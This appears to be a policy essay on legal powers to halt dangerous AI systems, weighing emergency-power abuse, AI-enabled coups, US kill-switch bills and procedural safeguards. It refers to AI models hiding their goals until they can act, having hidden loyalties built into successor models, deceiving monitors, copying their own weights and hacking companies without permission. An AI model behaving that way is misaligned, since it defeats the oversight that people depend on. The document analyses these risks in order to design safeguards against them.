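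Failure to stop a harmful system may be more common than abuse of halt powers. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models from different laboratories independently classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm, under a protocol fixed in advance. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. When a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal authority or an institution to use it for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly the technical means for physical harms and AI agents. A halt law would therefore help least with agents unless it also required companies to build and test a way of stopping them. Few of these incidents resemble a runaway training run, so the 80% figure is weak evidence of how often officials would miss one.

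People also hesitate when they have both the means and the authority to act. Perez describes a man caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, and the man later died. Sobel and Leeson blame the slow response to Hurricane Katrina partly on excessive caution and on the layers of bureaucracy that had to approve decisions. Officials also have a reason to wait because halting a harmless model will immediately anger the company and its customers, while waiting may turn out to cause no harm.

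### What other emergencies show

The Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, has identified 123 statutory powers that may become available when a president declares a national emergency, and 13 more that require a declaration by Congress. Little, on the History website, gives a newer figure of at least 150 presidential powers. The powers cover very different subjects, including the disposal of garbage at sea, according to The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting*.

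Many emergencies last a decade or more. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* quotes an older Brennan Center count of 25 that had lasted at least ten years. The oldest dates from the Iranian hostage crisis of 1979, and presidents had renewed it for 39 years by the time of that count.

These numbers overstate the problem, because most of the emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments or individuals, which would lapse if the emergency ended. *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (Goitein, 2025) finds "surprisingly little abuse" of emergency powers until recent years. But that record depended heavily on presidents' restraint. An analysis in The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term from 1981 until Trump's second term, and that Trump has since far exceeded that rate.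 One of his declarations was an energy emergency, on the ground that the country had too little supply. An article in Lawfare argues that this was a pretext for avoiding environmental laws, noting that the administration was also working against more than 26 gigawatts of new wind power.

Research on other countries points the same way. About nine in ten constitutions have emergency clauses, but they differ in how much extra power they give the executive. In *Emergencies*, the economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022) tested whether these clauses help governments cope with natural disasters. Controlling for each disaster's severity, they found that more people died where the clauses gave the executive more power. They hadn't expected this, and thought the most plausible explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their power. They also found that the easier it is to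 declare an emergency, the more basic human rights suffer.

*Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?* (Bjørnskov and Voigt, 2018) found that during an economic crisis, governments are more likely to declare an emergency over political turmoil. Its results also suggest that constitutional limits constrain even governments that took power in a military coup, which is mildly encouraging for anyone drafting safeguards. A 2024 version of the study counts at least 137 countries that had an emergency between 1985 and 2014, so these findings don't rest on a few unusual states.

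The result about deaths probably does not apply well to AI. Countries that give their leaders sweeping emergency powers may have other problems that cause deaths. Disaster relief also depends on thousands of local officials and volunteers, who may do less when the central government takes charge, whereas a halt order needs the cooperation of a few companies. The finding about rights is more relevant because it concerns how easily a leader can declare an emergency. The American record is more relevant still, since the same presidency, courts and Congress would be involved. It suggests that a halt power that is easy to renew would remain in use for years, and that officials would eventually use it for an unintended purpose.

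### Using control of AI to seize power

The most serious abuse would be to use a halt power as part of a coup. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to obey. If AI could do all their work, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. The argument assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts at skills such as hacking, strategy and weapons design.

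Forethought describes three ways in which a small group could exploit such systems. A head of state could insist that military robots and government AI obey the head of state personally. The chief executive of an AI company could have its models build hidden loyalties into their successors, which might then design the systems that the army buys. Researchers have already built models that hide their true goals until they can act on them, so testing might not reveal these loyalties. A few people could also keep the strongest models for themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack the military's equipment. They might need to control only a small force, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions.

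*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), which examines internal use of AI, argues that while a traditional coup needs many conspirators, one that relies on AI might need very few, leaving fewer people who might warn the authorities.

A halt power could lower the risk of a company's leaders secretly gathering power, because officials could stop the company from using its models internally before it trained another generation. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but its definition of catastrophic risk requires deaths, injuries or property damage, so a bloodless seizure of power might not qualify.

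The same power could raise the risk if the head of state was planning the coup. Suppose a president halts every private frontier project on safety grounds and keeps the government's own project running. Within a year or so, the president's staff could be the only people with the best models, even if every halt order was lawful. Forethought recommends more government oversight of frontier projects but advises against a single centralised project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. These recommendations are compatible only if the oversight doesn't eliminate the competing projects. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders could use the fear of a coup to install their own allies at the AI companies.

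A halt order that switches a model off for everyone gives nobody an advantage over the public, but one that exempts the government, or lets officials copy the weights and run them, concentrates power. To prevent this, a halt law could forbid officials to use any weights they secured, and could apply to government projects too. The second rule would need an independent enforcer, because a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss is unlikely to shut down the president's project.

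### The dispute over the bills

In October, Klaassen and Frazier called it "dangerously unclear" who would use the proposed kill switches, on what, and when. A poll had just found that six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity.

The complaint about who decides is the weakest, because the two House bills of July both name an official, although passing both would create some confusion. It is less clear what an order could shut off, particularly for an unfinished training run. The uncertainty about when an order is justified creates the greatest risk of abuse. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, hiding even a trivial action from a monitor would technically qualify as grounds for an order, so an official who wanted to act against a particular company could search its incident reports for an excuse.

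A critical commentary in CyberScoop similarly objects that the AI Kill Switch Act gives the cybersecurity agency too much discretion. It also argues that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is, and that foreign governments won't want to depend on American agents that Washington can order shut down. Foreign governments already had that worry after June. Lawyers and technologists writing for the University of Florida (2026) would rather lawmakers focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience. That is sensible, but testing and good design don't remove the need for a way to stop a model that passes its tests and then misbehaves.

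Supporters answer that the danger has already arrived. Congressman Ted Lieu (2026) said in August that Congress should pass the bill this year because advanced models were already hacking other companies without permission. Lieu's *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue* quotes someone comparing the AI industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake. On discretion, supporters can point to limits in the texts. *AI ‘kill switch’ bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) notes that Homeland Security could intervene only in a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model takes a risky action its developer didn't intend. Scott Franklin, a Republican cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, told Ripon Advance that it targets only "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models.

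These replies make a stronger case that a shutdown power is needed than that officials would use it fairly. Having few targets even makes favouritism easier. Lieu, who now has more influence over the outcome as the new chair of the House Democratic caucus, wants Congress to pass shutdown powers in the session that ends in early January (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). That would leave very little time to tighten the conditions for using them.

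### Whether companies would hide dangerous results

A company that reports a frightening test result gives officials a reason to stop its work. Critics can therefore argue that a halt power would make companies hide such results, or avoid running the tests that produce them.

A company could have a financial incentive to hide a result that might trigger a halt. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, a 45-day halt of the 100,000-chip cluster would idle computing time worth $216 million. If reporting a result carried a one-in-five chance of such a halt, the expected cost of reporting would be about $43 million. If the company thought it had a one-in-ten chance of being caught hiding the result, the penalty would have to exceed about $430 million to make reporting cheaper. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

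There is little evidence that companies behave this way. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. By the time of writing, OpenAI had not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI attributes this at least partly to uncertainty about what the law requires. The RubyGems case shows that reporting can fail without an American halt power, but not how much worse such a power would make reporting.

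Hiding a result is risky for a company because everyone who knows about it must stay silent, and executives who lie to investigators may go to prison. Aviation rules also give pilots a reason to report their mistakes. NASA collects confidential safety reports from pilots, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, though it can still ground the aircraft. An AI law could similarly protect a company from fines for what it reports promptly, while still allowing officials to stop the model.

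Protecting companies from the halt itself is riskier. The AI Kill Switch Act does this by exempting structured testing. The CyberScoop commentary objects to this exemption, and the objection is reasonable because the Hugging Face attack started in a test. A better rule would exempt bad behaviour only if it stays inside the test environment.

### Safeguards, and how much time they take

Suppose that at noon on a Monday an employee tells the Commerce Department that the company in Texas is training a model that deceives its monitors. Each day of training adds 3.5×10^24 operations, and a stop would idle $4.8 million of computing time per day. With no safeguards, an official could order a stop that afternoon and keep it in place indefinitely. The table adds safeguards to that power one at a time. The times are rough estimates.

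| Safeguard | Cost if the danger is real | Benefit if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger that requires actual harm | The run continues until the model harms someone | No order |
| Written reasons | Half a day's delay, or 1.7×10^24 operations | The company knows what it has to disprove |
| An independent technical finding beforehand | Five days with evaluators on site, or 1.7×10^25 operations; eleven weeks without them, or 2.7×10^26 | Evaluators can reject a weak case before the company loses anything |
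| A judge's approval beforehand | One day if only the government is heard, or 3.5×10^24 operations; two weeks with both sides, or 4.8×10^25 | A judge can reject a weak or malicious case |
| A court ruling within ten days afterwards | No delay | The stop ends after ten days, at a cost of $48 million |
| A vote of Congress within two weeks | No delay, but a deadlocked Congress ends the stop | The stop ends after two weeks, at a cost of $67 million |
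| Expiry after 45 days | No delay, but the run may resume on day 46 | The stop ends at a cost of $216 million |
| An exclusive procedure | No delay, unless another law would have been quicker | Officials can't repeat the order under another law |
| Compensation | No formal delay, but officials may hesitate | The company recovers some money but not its lead |

Requiring actual harm before a government can intervene protects best against its using the power on a pretext, but it also prevents the government from acting when a company's internal model is improving too fast and has not yet caused harm. A compromise is to list the conduct that would justify intervention, limited to what inspectors can verify, such as a model copying its own weights or disabling a monitor, and to exclude trivial cases.

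Officials can write down their reasons so quickly that there is hardly an argument against requiring it. Written reasons also make it harder for them to invent a better justification later, as the Pentagon tried to do with its memo on Anthropic.

Experts take much longer to reach an independent technical finding if they start from nothing. METR spent the eleven weeks listed in the table at Anthropic, and the Texas company could finish more than two and a half runs of 10^26 operations in that time. Evaluators who already worked at the company would be far quicker. Perez reports that Amodei proposed such an arrangement in September, and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it the same day. Even so, five days could be too long in an emergency. It would be safer to let officials stop the run first and require the evaluators' finding to extend the halt.

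If a new law requires officials to use only its procedure, they can't switch to a vaguer law when they dislike its conditions. The FRONTIER Act has such a requirement, and Goitein's account of the case law suggests that Congress may bind the president in this way. But a badly drafted trigger would then leave the president with no lawful way to act on a danger that Congress did not foresee.

Expiry dates do little if the official who issued an order can also renew it. The National Emergencies Act limits an emergency to one year unless the president renews it, but presidents have kept the Iranian emergency going for decades. Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency without the president's agreement, but the Supreme Court ruled such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

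In "The Emergency Constitution", a 2004 article about terrorism, Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed that emergency powers should lapse unless Congress renewed them by increasingly large majorities, so that nobody would have to assemble a majority to end them. The president could act alone for a week or two while Congress met. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for about two months. The next two months would require 60%, the two after that 70%, and every later two-month extension 80%. Ackerman also wanted opposition members to control the committees overseeing the emergency. South Africa's constitution has a milder version of the rising threshold, with a simple majority for the first extension and 60% for later ones.

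If Congress applied this schedule to the Texas run, 21 senators could end the stop after about six and a half months. This would make it very hard for a president to keep a rival company closed. But Ackerman was writing about terrorist attacks, after which the immediate danger usually fades. Model weights stay just as dangerous until someone finds a way to make them safe, so a small minority could restart a project that was still dangerous. Ackerman's supporters could answer that six months is long enough for Congress to pass an ordinary law about the model, which would need no supermajority under his scheme. That would work if Congress could agree on a law, but it has not yet passed one on frontier AI.

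Whether a government owes compensation for losses it causes in an emergency is an old question. Regulatory Transparency Project's *Checks, Balances, and Emergencies* uses the example of firefighters who tear down houses at the edge of a spreading fire to contain it. American courts have often refused to compensate owners in such cases, and a government that stopped a dangerous model would probably cite those rulings. A halt law could promise compensation only when a court found the order unjustified. This would protect companies from mistaken orders without making the government pay for justified ones, and it would give companies somewhat less reason to hide bad results.

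These safeguards work best if the quick ones apply before a stop and the slow ones afterwards. In the Texas example, Commerce could write its reasons and issue the order by midnight on Monday. The evaluators would report by Saturday, and a judge would rule by Thursday of the following week. If the danger was real, the run would have continued for an extra half a day. If it wasn't, the company would have lost about ten days and could recover the $48 million. The judge would need a rule for restarting, because Perez found that none of forty AI laws, policies and standards fully covers how officials should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when the system may run again. The law would also have to forbid a second order on the same evidence, or officials could stop the company again the next morning.
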